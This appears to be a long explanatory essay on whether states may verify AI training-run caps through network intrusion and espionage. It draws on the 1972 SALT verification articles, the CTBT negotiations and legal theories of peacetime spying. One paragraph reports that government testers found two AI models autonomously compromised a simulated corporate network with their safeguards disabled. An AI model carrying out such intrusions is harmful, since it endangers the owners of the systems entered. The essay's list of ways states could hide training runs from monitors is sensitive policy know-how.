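# Network Intrusion and Espionage as Means of Verifying AI Treaties

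## Why anyone would verify an AI treaty by breaking into networks

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a treaty party keeps its obligations. States do some of it together, by inspecting each other's sites and exchanging data, and some of it alone. In their first agreements to limit strategic nuclear arms, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each would check the other with its "national technical means" (NTM) and use them consistently with international law. The term, which later treaties kept, refers to a state's own intelligence systems, such as satellites. Satellite photographs could establish how many missile silos the other side had dug, without its permission.

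A treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict activity inside computers, which satellites cannot photograph. An intelligence service can observe that activity through network intrusion, which means entering a computer system without permission from its owner or from the state where it is located. At least one draft treaty text already lists "cyber" among national technical means. Whether that 1972 formula covers intrusion is a question of law and strategy, but the answer depends first on what an intruder could learn that a satellite could not.

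Nuclear history offers two models of verification, and Panda (2026) complains in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, that writers on AI switch freely between them. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects individual states to confirm that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. In the second, arms control verification, the parties to an agreement judge whether the behavior they observe in each other fits the limits they accepted. Intrusion by one state's intelligence service belongs to this second model. Panda also explains why governments take risks to get such evidence. A government that does not know what its adversary can do tends to plan for the worst case, and in AI the worst cases include an adversary crossing some key threshold first.

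### The cap and the suspicion

Proposals for AI treaties often count computation, much as a missile treaty can count missiles. A training run is the computation that produces or changes an AI model, and engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations. It produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with about 10^25 operations. They name two breaches that a verifier would have to catch: a forbidden data center, and a forbidden training run, which may take place in a permitted data center.

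Suppose that states A and B agree to cap every training run at 10^25 operations. A private laboratory in B rents servers from a cloud company that serves many customers at once. Some of the servers are in B and others are in state C, which has not joined the treaty. A's government suspects that the laboratory is exceeding the cap. Its intelligence service can enter the cloud company's network from abroad and read the job records, which show what each customer ran, on how many chips and for how long. A plans not to change or damage anything. May A do this, and would it strengthen the treaty?

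The example includes State C because computing crosses borders easily. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a similar case, a US-China agreement to declare all training runs above a set size, and concedes that a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training capacity. Governments already worry about such hosts. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

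### What A can learn from outside

A can learn a good deal without breaking into any network. Commercial satellites resolve details smaller than a meter, which Wasil and colleagues note is enough to pick out specialized cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. Infrared images show the heat that the chips give off, which is hard to mask. Customs records can reveal a surge in chip imports far beyond what a region's declared data centers need, and financial records can reveal who paid. A can also measure the electricity reaching a site and roughly estimate how many operations its chips perform. From these sources together, A can learn where B's data centers are, about how large they are and how much energy they use.

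B can try to thwart detection at each point. Wasil and colleagues list several countermeasures, including building underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water, putting the data center inside a power plant, buying through shell companies, and making chips domestically. A state can also spread its computing over many small sites. Their list of national technical means makes it hard to separate sensing from spying, because it includes power grid data obtained by espionage under energy monitoring. They define the category as methods that don't need the other state's approval, so reading the cloud company's job records would also qualify. The 1972 wording also required consistency with international law, a condition their definition leaves out.

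The deeper difficulty is that even if B hides nothing, A can't tell from power data how the chips were used. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At those rates, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A site with 50,000 of these chips draws 70 megawatts and finishes the run in just under six days. In a year at full load, it uses enough electricity for some 63 such runs. A's power data would look much the same whether the site had completed sixty of them, one enormous run, or none because its chips spent the year answering customers' questions. Newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt-hour, so the estimate is even less precise unless A knows which chips are in the building.

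Even with a perfect count of operations, A would not know what the resulting model can do. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes for the sake of caution that better algorithms may drastically raise the capability achievable with a given amount of computing. A model trained just under the cap in one year could then outperform a model trained well over it a few years earlier. If A mainly fears a dangerous model and uses the cap only as a proxy, it would have to estimate the amount of computing from outside evidence, and then estimate the model's capability from the amount of computing.

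Harack and colleagues therefore give a modest role to unilateral methods, which help a state understand the broad shape of another's activity, such as its investment in computing and power. They write that detailed knowledge of the computations themselves "is not reliably available to other states", and they rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable today. They expect such rules to become verifiable within about five years if governments work at it seriously, mostly through monitoring technology that both sides consent to.

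Daley describes a similar gap in the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would have required on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections would have provided reassurance but also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive checking. A and B could follow that precedent and leave training runs uncapped, or they could agree on inspectors and logs. Intrusion appeals to A because it seems to offer a third option, in which A gets the evidence without B having to grant access.

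### What the records inside would show

To judge whether the laboratory broke the cap, A needs little more than the cloud company's job records and bills, which show how many chips the laboratory used and for how long. Multiplying the chip hours by the speed of the chips gives the maximum number of operations the laboratory could have performed. The records also separate one customer's use from another's, which a power meter outside the fence cannot do.

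The laboratory's own files reveal more. A training configuration lists how many weights the model has and how many tokens, or word fragments, it will process. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is a fifth over the cap. (The rule fits models that use all their weights for every token; for others, A would count only the weights in use.) Progress logs would show whether the run went ahead as planned. A could also check the estimate against the job records, where a run of this size should appear as at least 8 million chip-hours on the chips described above.

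If the laboratory splits the run, doing 60 percent of the work on servers in B and 40 percent in C, each portion falls below 10^25. A could then read every job record in B and find no breach. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will manage such splitting with little loss of efficiency. A may therefore need evidence from the servers in C to interpret what it finds in B.

Records of what the model can do are more sensitive. Laboratories keep the results of their own tests for dangerous abilities. Without those results, A could copy the weights and test the model itself, but it would then possess the thing the treaty was meant to restrain. A could check compliance from a count of chip-hours while learning rather little else. But an intelligence service that has reached the job records may not be far from the training code and the weights, and B cannot know where it stopped. Access that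 reassures one state about another's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis, a general point that Daley traces to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

Inspectors could see many of the same records. Wasil and colleagues propose audits of a developer's documents and training transcripts, interviews with its staff and, potentially, reviews of its code. Daley imagines a legal duty for laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records for a joint secretariat. These arrangements need B's consent, but the records they produce have an advantage as evidence, because B has vouched for them and can be held to them. A stolen record may be incomplete or planted. If A finds no sign of a forbidden run, it has learned only about the systems it entered, and a laboratory that expected intrusion could do the work on a network A has not found. Intrusion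 is therefore much better at catching a breach than at confirming compliance, which is what a treaty needs most of the time.

### Reading and breaking

Network intrusion can be used for espionage or for attack. Cyber espionage is intrusion by a state to copy or observe information, without meaning to damage or disrupt anything. A cyber attack is intrusion meant to alter, disrupt or destroy data or equipment. A commits espionage if it copies the job records, and carries out an attack if it goes on to corrupt the laboratory's data or halt the run. The two differ in purpose and effect, but the entry itself may look the same, so a defender in B who discovers an unknown intruder in the cloud company's network has to guess the purpose at first.

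Intrusion used to require scarce experts, which kept it rare, but that is changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The newer model's median cost was $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), though the institute had switched off the model's safeguards and a misconfiguration affected the test.

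### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty limiting frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) is in force, but calls for limits have grown louder. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to "pace" the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed an international compact that would include independent checks. His proposal falls some way short of a cap on training runs, but any check between rival states raises the question of who may inspect what.

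In late September, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Neither side can use the channel to check the other, because each government chooses what to send through it.

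Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Bessent said that they had agreed on one substantive point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions no means of verifying that promise. It would be hard to verify, because a human's presence in a chain of command is even harder to detect by satellite than a training run.

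## What "consistent with international law" allowed and excluded in the SALT agreements

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles, and the five-year Interim Agreement largely froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement cover verification in almost identical words. If A and B copied that article into an agreement capping training runs, whether it allowed A's presence inside the cloud company's network would depend on a phrase about international law that the 1972 delegations left undefined.

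### The condition in the first paragraph

Paragraph 1 obliges each party to use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law" to give assurance of compliance. Paragraph 2, the non-interference clause, forbids each party to obstruct the other's means, but it covers only means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". Paragraph 3, the concealment clause, forbids each party to deliberately hide treaty-relevant activity from national technical means. It does not require either party to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a country that already assembled submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

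The treaty therefore bars B from interfering with A's method only if that method is lawful. If it is unlawful, B may obstruct it without breaking the treaty, and A has arguably broken the treaty, because paragraph 1 makes lawful use a duty ("shall use"). The article does not make any method lawful, so A has to establish that its method is lawful under general international law before the protection begins.

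The concealment clause in paragraph 3 does not repeat the condition, but it is better read as covering only lawful technical means, like the other two paragraphs. A determined lawyer could argue that it forbids hiding from unlawful means too. Oddly, B would then be free to block an unlawful method under paragraph 2 but not to hide from it under paragraph 3.

Two weeks after the signing, the US State Department (1972) explained the article in a letter recommending that the president send the treaty to the Senate. The department gave interference with a satellite in orbit as its example of what the article forbade, and assured senators that paragraph 1 called for no change in how the United States operated its systems. This is good evidence of what the US government wanted the phrase to mean, but it is one party's explanation to its own legislature.

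The delegations could define a term when they wanted to. *Interim Agreement*, a reprint of that text with the statements made on both agreements, includes an understanding that a missile silo is "significantly increased" if it has grown by more than 10 to 15 percent. Another statement sets the power of a particular American radar at three million watt-square meters. None of the statements defines national technical means or names a principle of international law. However, one exempts large radars from a limit if their owner uses them as national technical means, which shows that the term covered more than satellites.

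### From espionage to accepted practice

Ten years earlier, in 1962, the Soviet Union had denied that observation from space could be lawful. Its delegates asked a United Nations subcommittee to declare that gathering intelligence on foreign states from orbit was incompatible with humanity's peaceful aims in space. Moscow had raised a similar objection in 1955, when Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each bloc let the other fly over its territory. In *The Role of Technology in Covert Intelligence Collection*, the former CIA official Herbert Scoville (1974) recalls that Moscow dismissed the idea as legalized espionage.

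According to Soraghan's *Reconnaissance Satellites*, a 1967 law review article, the argument behind this proposal depended on the location of what was observed. Soviet spokesmen held that a military installation was "a secret guarded by a sovereign state", and that anyone who obtained the secret intruded on that state's sovereignty, whether the observer was in an aircraft, in orbit or on a ship in the open ocean. One delegate called the altitude of observation "immaterial". On this view, A would violate B's sovereignty by intruding on its network to read the job records, and also by photographing the data center's cooling units from space.

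Soraghan objected that the doctrine let Moscow alone decide what was illegal, because any fact was protected once the Soviet government wanted it kept secret. But he thought the doctrine was new only in degree, since national and international courts had occasionally accepted that a state may object to acts abroad because of their effects at home.

American officials replied that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive rather than non-military, and that an open society needed some way to learn about the preparations of a closed one. Their main argument, though, was that satellites stay outside every state's territory. Territorial sovereignty, a state's exclusive right to exercise governmental power on its territory, includes the airspace above that territory but stops somewhere below the satellites. Senator Albert Gore told the UN in December 1962 that observation from space was as lawful as observation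 from the high seas. *Surveillance from Space* (1963), an article by the law professor Howard Taubenfeld in Air & Space Forces Magazine, adds that Washington held the same view of observation from free airspace and from friendly countries. Taubenfeld also noted that defending satellites on this ground implies that surveillance from inside another state's airspace is unlawful.

The Soviet objections stopped in the autumn of 1963. Soraghan found a Soviet jurist still condemning espionage from space that September but found no later objections, even when the subcommittee spent much of a 1964 session on the legal principles of space. Scoville suggests that Moscow may have changed its mind because it had acquired its own reconnaissance satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not ban reconnaissance, but Scoville points out that no document of the period specifically endorsed it either. States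 kept launching satellites, and other states either stopped objecting or had never objected.

Lawyers can treat a pattern like this as evidence of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. By 1974 Scoville was confident that satellite reconnaissance had "widespread international legality". He inferred this from the two 1972 agreements and from the lack of objections by third countries.

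### Why nobody defined the phrase

By the time the SALT delegations met in 1969, each government had satellites over the other's territory, but neither would say so in public. According to declassified records cited in The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American spy satellites, wanted no official statement that they existed. In 1969, the head of NASA proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system built only to verify treaties. The Nixon administration did not take up the proposal, and the delegations settled on a euphemism.

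The Soviet side had its own reasons to want the two clauses. An American debriefing on the talks that ended in December 1970 recorded a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". It also recorded an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with national means or conceal things in ways that departed from its usual building practices. The final text included both ideas.

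The American delegation wanted something more explicit about its own methods, so it planned to state on the record that the duty to act lawfully "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures". The Soviet delegation had agreed not to respond, and the United States could later have presented that silence as assent. On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed their position and said they would reply, if the Americans read the statement, that Article XII was adequate and needed no interpretation.

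Agencies in Washington could not agree on a response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal statement for the record, while the State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency wanted none. In a memorandum that March, Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, recorded speculation that without the statement the Soviets might one day "challenge satellites or third country ground stations". The published collection of agreed and unilateral statements contains nothing of the kind, so the agencies that opposed a statement seem to have prevailed. However, the State Department's letter in June repeated the proposed statement almost word for word, to an audience that would not contradict it.

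These records show that American officials knew the phrase was open to interpretation and signed anyway. The records do not explain the Soviet reversal. A plausible guess is that Moscow was ready to tolerate satellites, which it also used, but not to approve everything else the United States was doing, including its listening stations along the Soviet border. The history in The Space Review reports no discussion of agents or of devices planted on the other side's soil. The purpose of the arrangement is one clue to the delegations' view of those methods, if they had one. According to the official narrative reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers had looked intensively for ways to verify an agreement "without requiring access to the territory of the other side".

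The parties to the 1972 agreements must have regarded at least some technical means as already lawful, since otherwise paragraph 2 would have protected nothing. Satellites are the obvious candidate. The agreements did not make any unlawful method lawful. Later writers tend to claim more than this. Scoville calls the agreements the final seal of approval for photography from space, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, that non-interference clauses "legalized surveillance".

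### Seven methods of collection

An aircraft and a satellite can photograph the same secret at a missile silo. Under the Soviet theory of 1962, both were espionage. By 1972 the two governments had accepted the satellite, but an uninvited aircraft over the silo still violated Soviet airspace. The distinction must therefore have depended on something other than the secrecy of the target. The table compares seven methods on three possible grounds: where the collector is, whether the method touches anything in the target state, and what states had accepted by 1972.

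| Method | Where the collector is | Contact with the target state | Standing in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Orbit | None | Tacit acceptance since 1963 |
| Ship outside territorial waters | High seas | None | Common practice on both sides |
| Listening post in a willing third country | A consenting state | None | Common practice, with some American worry about a later challenge |
| Aircraft over the target | The target's airspace | Physical entry | No acceptance |
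| Recruited agent | The target's territory | Physical presence | Universal practice, and a crime in almost every state |
| Cable tap | Depends on where the cable runs | A device on the cable | No open acceptance |
| Remote intrusion | The collector's own country | Commands run and data copied on the target's machines | Not a case the delegations considered |

The first column explains most of what governments did. In 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane near the Arctic coast. Washington insisted that the plane had stayed over international waters, and Moscow claimed that it had entered Soviet airspace. Scoville reports that the crew, after their release, admitted having been over Soviet territory. The two governments disagreed about where the plane had been, but both argued as though its position decided the matter. Staying in international waters did not guarantee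 safety, however, since North Korea seized the intelligence ship *Pueblo* while, according to Scoville, it was operating quite legally in such waters.

Scoville sorts methods in a similar way, but by how provocative they are rather than by their legality. He writes that an electronic receiver on a ship far out at sea is quite different from one "planted surreptitiously within a Soviet missile test center", though both might record the same signal. He also discusses posts in third countries. He knew of no official protest to Turkey over the large American radar there, which tracked Soviet missile launches. The political risk he saw was American dependence on Turkish goodwill.

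But a collector's position cannot fully explain what was allowed, because no treaty had fixed the boundary between airspace and outer space, and someone had to decide that orbit lay outside national territory. Soraghan traces the freedom of orbit to the lack of protest from the countries that satellites had been crossing since 1957. The rule about where a collector may operate therefore rested on what states had accepted. Widespread practice, or even silence, is not enough to establish acceptance. Every major power ran agents and imprisoned the other side's, and the Soviet government tracked American U-2 flights for nearly four years without public protest, yet neither running agents nor flying over another country's territory became a right.

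The middle column mattered little in 1972, because whether a method touched its target nearly always depended on where the collector was. Satellites, ships and border stations collected light and radio waves that had already left the target. Even the radar in Turkey, which sent out a beam, had "no effect on the object in space", in Scoville's words. A collector who wanted to touch something in the Soviet Union generally had to go there or send someone. Cable tapping is the exception among the older methods, because a submarine may lawfully operate on the seabed beyond territorial waters, but it attaches a device to a line that carries another state's private messages. The SALT texts do not resolve that case.

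The two grounds lead to opposite conclusions about a remote intrusion. If only the collector's position counts, the intrusion resembles listening from a ship, because A's officer never leaves home. If contact counts, it resembles the receiver planted in the test center, because A's commands run on a server in B and copy records that would otherwise have stayed there. The second comparison seems closer to the reasoning of 1972. A satellite photographs light that has left the silo, and the negotiators wanted methods that needed no access to the other side's territory. But the collector's position mattered because of territorial sovereignty, and states disagree about whether a remote intrusion that only copies data violates it. Until they agree, A cannot show that its method meets the condition in paragraph 1.

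The servers in C present a further problem because C has not agreed to anything, whereas Turkey had agreed to host the American stations. A clause between A and B cannot give A permission on C's behalf.

The phrase "consistent with international law" still left room for new methods, provided that states came to regard them as lawful. The negotiators had referred to general law instead of listing approved methods, and satellites had gone from alleged espionage to accepted practice in about a decade. American officials also had some reason to avoid a fixed baseline. In 1969 an NRO officer warned that if any change in satellite practice could be grounds for a treaty challenge, the first launch of HEXAGON would bring one, because the new satellite carried four film-return capsules and earlier types carried two.

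### The formula in later treaties

Negotiators reused the 1972 formula for almost four decades. Writing in 2010, Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, traced it through a series of nuclear treaties between the two powers: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), SALT II (1979, never ratified), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START, 1991) and New START (2010). The multilateral Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 also contains it. Some of these treaties added inspections, which gave each side agreed access to the other's territory, while national technical means operated from outside it.

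The Uppsala group's database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, and it classes all ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment as bilateral. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty with a promise not to obstruct national technical means "would be novel". This overstates the case, because the CFE Treaty contains a non-interference clause, and so does the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which is open to every state. The group's post does not explain how they coded these two clauses. Still, most of these promises were between two governments that both had satellites to protect.

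### China and the test ban talks

The CTBT negotiations, held in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, brought the formula before dozens of governments, including some with little or nothing to gain from it. Delegates planned a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, and argued until the end about whether a state could also use its own intelligence, especially to support a request for an on-site inspection. Johnson (2009), who followed the negotiations from Geneva, reports in *Unfinished Business* that national technical means "meant different things to different participants".

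The United States wanted to admit any kind of data. It often cited Iraq's nuclear program, whose extent became known only in 1991, as proof that an international system was not enough on its own. China and Pakistan wanted no such data admitted, and both said that false American intelligence had harmed them. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, complained of "a self-assumed mandate" to act as the world's police. In China's view, states could develop national technical means for use "within the scope of their sovereignty", but using them outside their own jurisdiction was unacceptable. Taken literally, this would have ruled out satellite photographs of another country's test site, which is close to what the Soviet Union had argued in 1962.

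Russia had meanwhile changed its position. It would accept national data of the same type as the treaty's own sensors produced, but it wanted a definite exclusion of intercepted communications and information from human sources, both of which it characterized as espionage. This test depends on the kind of information, regardless of the collector's location, so it would have excluded even communications intercepted lawfully on the high seas. Records copied from a cloud company's servers are much more like intercepted communications than seismic readings, so A's intrusion would fail the Russian test however remote it was.

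Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, included national technical means in the June 1996 draft treaty on the familiar condition that states use them consistently with international law. Johnson describes this as "a phrase understood to exclude espionage" and says that it satisfied both the United States and Russia. This is the most direct statement by an observer of the talks about what the phrase excludes. But Johnson does not say who shared the understanding or what they counted as espionage, and the treaty does not define the word.

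Article IV, paragraph 5 of the final text lets states use information from national technical means on the same condition as in 1972, but also names one of the legal principles they must observe, "respect for the sovereignty of States". The US government's commentary on the treaty, *Article IV*, reports that the new words came from states with reservations about any mention of national technical means. It maintains that the words create "no additional constraints", because respect for sovereignty was already one of those principles. The commentary's list of permitted means, which it says is incomplete, includes satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations but not agents or network intrusion.

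The American argument also applies to the older treaties. If the words about sovereignty add nothing, then respect for sovereignty had been part of the condition since 1972. An intrusion that violates sovereignty would therefore be unprotected under the SALT agreements, INF and START, whose shorter formula does not mention sovereignty, just as it would be under the CTBT.

Unlike the 1972 articles, the CTBT also affirms each state's right to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. This right would matter to an AI laboratory, because nearly everything on the servers of a cloud company with many customers fits that description.

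China accepted the compromise without much enthusiasm. Its firmest demands late in the talks concerned abuse of on-site inspections, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of a report published by Stanford University. It won a concession that an inspection would need 30 votes in the 51-member council instead of the simple majority required in the draft. In Johnson's account, Russia applied the word "espionage" to intercepts and human sources, while India, Pakistan and others raised it about inspectors. China's recorded objections to national technical means concern selectivity, false intelligence and jurisdiction. China was the second state to sign, on 24 September 1996, although Sha listed several disappointments with the text, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research center.

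### What remains after New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, and its non-interference clause lapsed with it in February 2026. Most of the other non-interference clauses had already stopped applying. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, the United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and the INF Treaty ended in 2019. Russia left the CFE Treaty in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their own participation. The CTBT has never entered into force. In September 2025, the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), a text for the states that have ratified the treaty, described its prospects as "unclear".

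The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Krepon called "long-forgotten" even in 2010, is the clearest surviving example. It limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and renews every five years unless one side gives six months' notice. It took effect in December 1990, so a new term would have begun in December 2025 unless one side had given notice. Its clause protects national technical means used to verify that one limit. A satellite that watches test sites may also watch missile bases, so in practice the clause could protect more than it was meant to. But a government that relied on it to protect missile monitoring would have a weak case.

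Satellite reconnaissance remained lawful after New START ended. States had accepted it before 1972, and the treaties assumed it was lawful. But Russia and the United States lost each other's promise not to interfere with reconnaissance used to verify limits on strategic weapons. China never made such a promise to either of them. Of the treaties discussed here, it has signed only the CTBT, which it has not ratified.

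## Is peacetime espionage lawful?

Reconnaissance satellites became lawful because other states stopped objecting to them. States have never accepted agents, intercepts or network intrusion as openly. Whether A's reading of the cloud company's job records is "consistent with international law" therefore depends on how general international law treats spying in peacetime.

No treaty settles whether peacetime espionage is lawful. In 1880 the Institute of International Law, a private body of jurists, rejected a proposal for a treaty suppressing all espionage, according to *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020). In 1996, Demarest's *Espionage in International Law* still called the law on peacetime espionage "virtually unstated".

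### Three positions

The modern debate largely began with a 1962 volume of essays, written after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. One contributor, the American law professor Quincy Wright, argued that espionage is unlawful (quoted in Forcese, 2011, *Spies Without Borders*). He reasoned that each state may decide what to make a crime on its own territory, and that other states must respect that choice. In his view, a government therefore intervenes unlawfully when an agent acting for it breaks another state's espionage law. A Dutch court had taken the same view in 1949, when it called state-ordered spying in peacetime an "international delinquency".

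Wright made an exception for local laws that conflict with the state's own international obligations, and this could help A. If B uses its secrecy laws to hide a training run that it has promised not to hide, A arguably no longer has to respect those laws. But A's officer would also be breaking B's ordinary law against breaking into computers, which does not conflict with the treaty.

Wright's argument is too broad, because it implies that a foreign agent violates sovereignty by breaking any local law, even a speed limit. Forcese doubts that every such breach violates sovereignty. Wright was also writing about agents who enter the country, which A's officer never does.

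Julius Stone, a Sydney law professor, took the opposite view in the same volume. He found "no sufficient warrant" for saying that international law prohibits state-authorized espionage in peacetime, and described a system in which states tolerate each other's spying. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1991. It found no treaty on peacetime espionage and no custom that permitted, prohibited or regulated the practice, so it could not call espionage unlawful. Stone approved of spying's "red-light function", which includes warning a state of a surprise attack, but wanted to limit a destructive "green-light function", presumably spying that encourages an attack. He left open how the law could separate the two.

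Richard Falk, another contributor, thought it "probably not useful to debate the legality" of espionage in traditional terms, and described spying as both tolerated and illegal. Many later scholars share his doubt about the general question and ask narrower ones instead. They argue that the law neither authorizes nor forbids espionage as such, but that a particular method can be unlawful. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, gives the example of an agent who secretly enters another country and installs spyware with a USB stick. According to the manual, the agent's state violates sovereignty, but a state that gathers the same information by satellite does not. Forcese calls the result a "checkerboard", in which rules on torture, embassies and sovereignty restrict some practices in some places.

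This third position has the advantage of using rules that states already accept. Lubin objects that it makes legality depend on how a state spies, never on why. It also favors rich states, because it allows expensive remote collection and forbids the cheaper kind that relies on agents. It depends, too, on territorial lines that are hard to draw when an officer in one country copies files in a second through servers in a third. Lubin would rather judge spying mainly by its purpose, and accepts only the purposes of protecting national security and promoting international stability.

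### The Lotus case

Lawyers who think that states may spy because nothing forbids it rely on the 1927 *Lotus* judgment. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, and France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled for Turkey after the judges divided six to six and the president cast the deciding vote. The court reasoned that international law rests on the consent of states, so it would not presume restrictions on their independence. France had to point to a rule that prohibited the prosecution, and it could not.

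Applied to espionage, this reasoning puts the burden on B to find a rule that A has broken. Falk summarized the idea: "a state may do whatever it is not expressly forbidden to do". He also noticed that it would allow the United States to launch observation satellites and the Soviet Union to shoot them down if it claimed self-defense.

Opponents of espionage cite a different passage of the same judgment, in which the court held that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is a ban on using its power inside another country unless some rule permits it. The presumption is therefore reversed inside B, and A must point to a rule that permits its actions. The court did not have to apply this restriction to Turkey, because Turkey had tried the officer on its own soil.

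The two readings can be reconciled if "power" means governmental power. Watching a port from a café is something a tourist could do, but searching an office normally requires the state's authority. In 2007 a Canadian court took a strict view and refused Canada's security intelligence service a warrant for covert surveillance abroad, partly because acting without the other state's consent would probably violate sovereign equality and non-intervention. Forcese thinks the court treated the law as clearer than it is. Reading job records on a server seems closer to searching an office than to watching a port. Whether the comparison holds when no officer enters the country depends on how sovereignty applies in cyberspace, and governments disagree about that.

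### Why universal practice is not enough

A state could look to custom for permission to spy, since practically every government that can afford to spy does so. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* reports that defenders of espionage have argued in recent years that custom has created exceptions to the rules that would otherwise prohibit it. But custom also requires states to believe that the law entitles or obliges them to act as they do, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

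Governments rarely say they believe spying is lawful. They deny their own operations and imprison other countries' agents. *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* (Chesterman, 2006) concludes that state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is lawful, "appear to run in opposite directions". Wright had earlier written that states spy with "a sense of wrong".

The prosecutions are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Chesterman points out, a state may try a foreign spy only to protect its secrets or discourage spying, without claiming that the spy's government broke international law. Forcese reports that states seldom make that claim even when they expel diplomats for spying. Three American scholars suggested in 1973 that the small number of formal protests might show a reluctant admission that such spying is lawful.

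When governments do protest, they often object to the method. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, China insisted that it was gathering weather data, while the US secretary of state said that it had violated American sovereignty and international law, according to the Just Security podcast. A foreign balloon needs permission to enter American airspace whatever its purpose, so the protest does not show that the United States, which spies on other countries itself, considers all spying unlawful.

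Lubin uses a distinction made by the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld to explain why states both spy and punish spies. If a state had a claim-right to collect information, other states would have a duty not to interfere. If it has only a liberty, it does no wrong by collecting the information, but other states do no wrong by stopping it. Lubin argues that every state has a liberty to spy and no state has a duty to tolerate being spied on. In 2013, Germany protested when it learned that the United States had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's communications. In 2015, it emerged that German intelligence had spied on European ministries at the United States' request. Lubin thinks custom allows both governments' behavior, though many would call it hypocrisy.

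The theory explains why states arrest foreign spies better than it explains why they deny their own spying. A state with a liberty to spy could admit to spying and still protect its sources. Lubin answers that espionage is an open secret, and that practice can shape the law even when the details stay hidden. That may be so, but states might also spy widely if they considered it unlawful but worthwhile. The same problem arises with embassies. A widely ratified convention protects their premises and communications, but when Congress debated the surveillance of foreign missions in 1978, the administration offered a list of countries that spied on American ones. Forcese replies that a common violation is still a violation. The practice shows that states widely tolerate spying, but not that they have accepted a right to spy.

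### The case for spying to check a treaty

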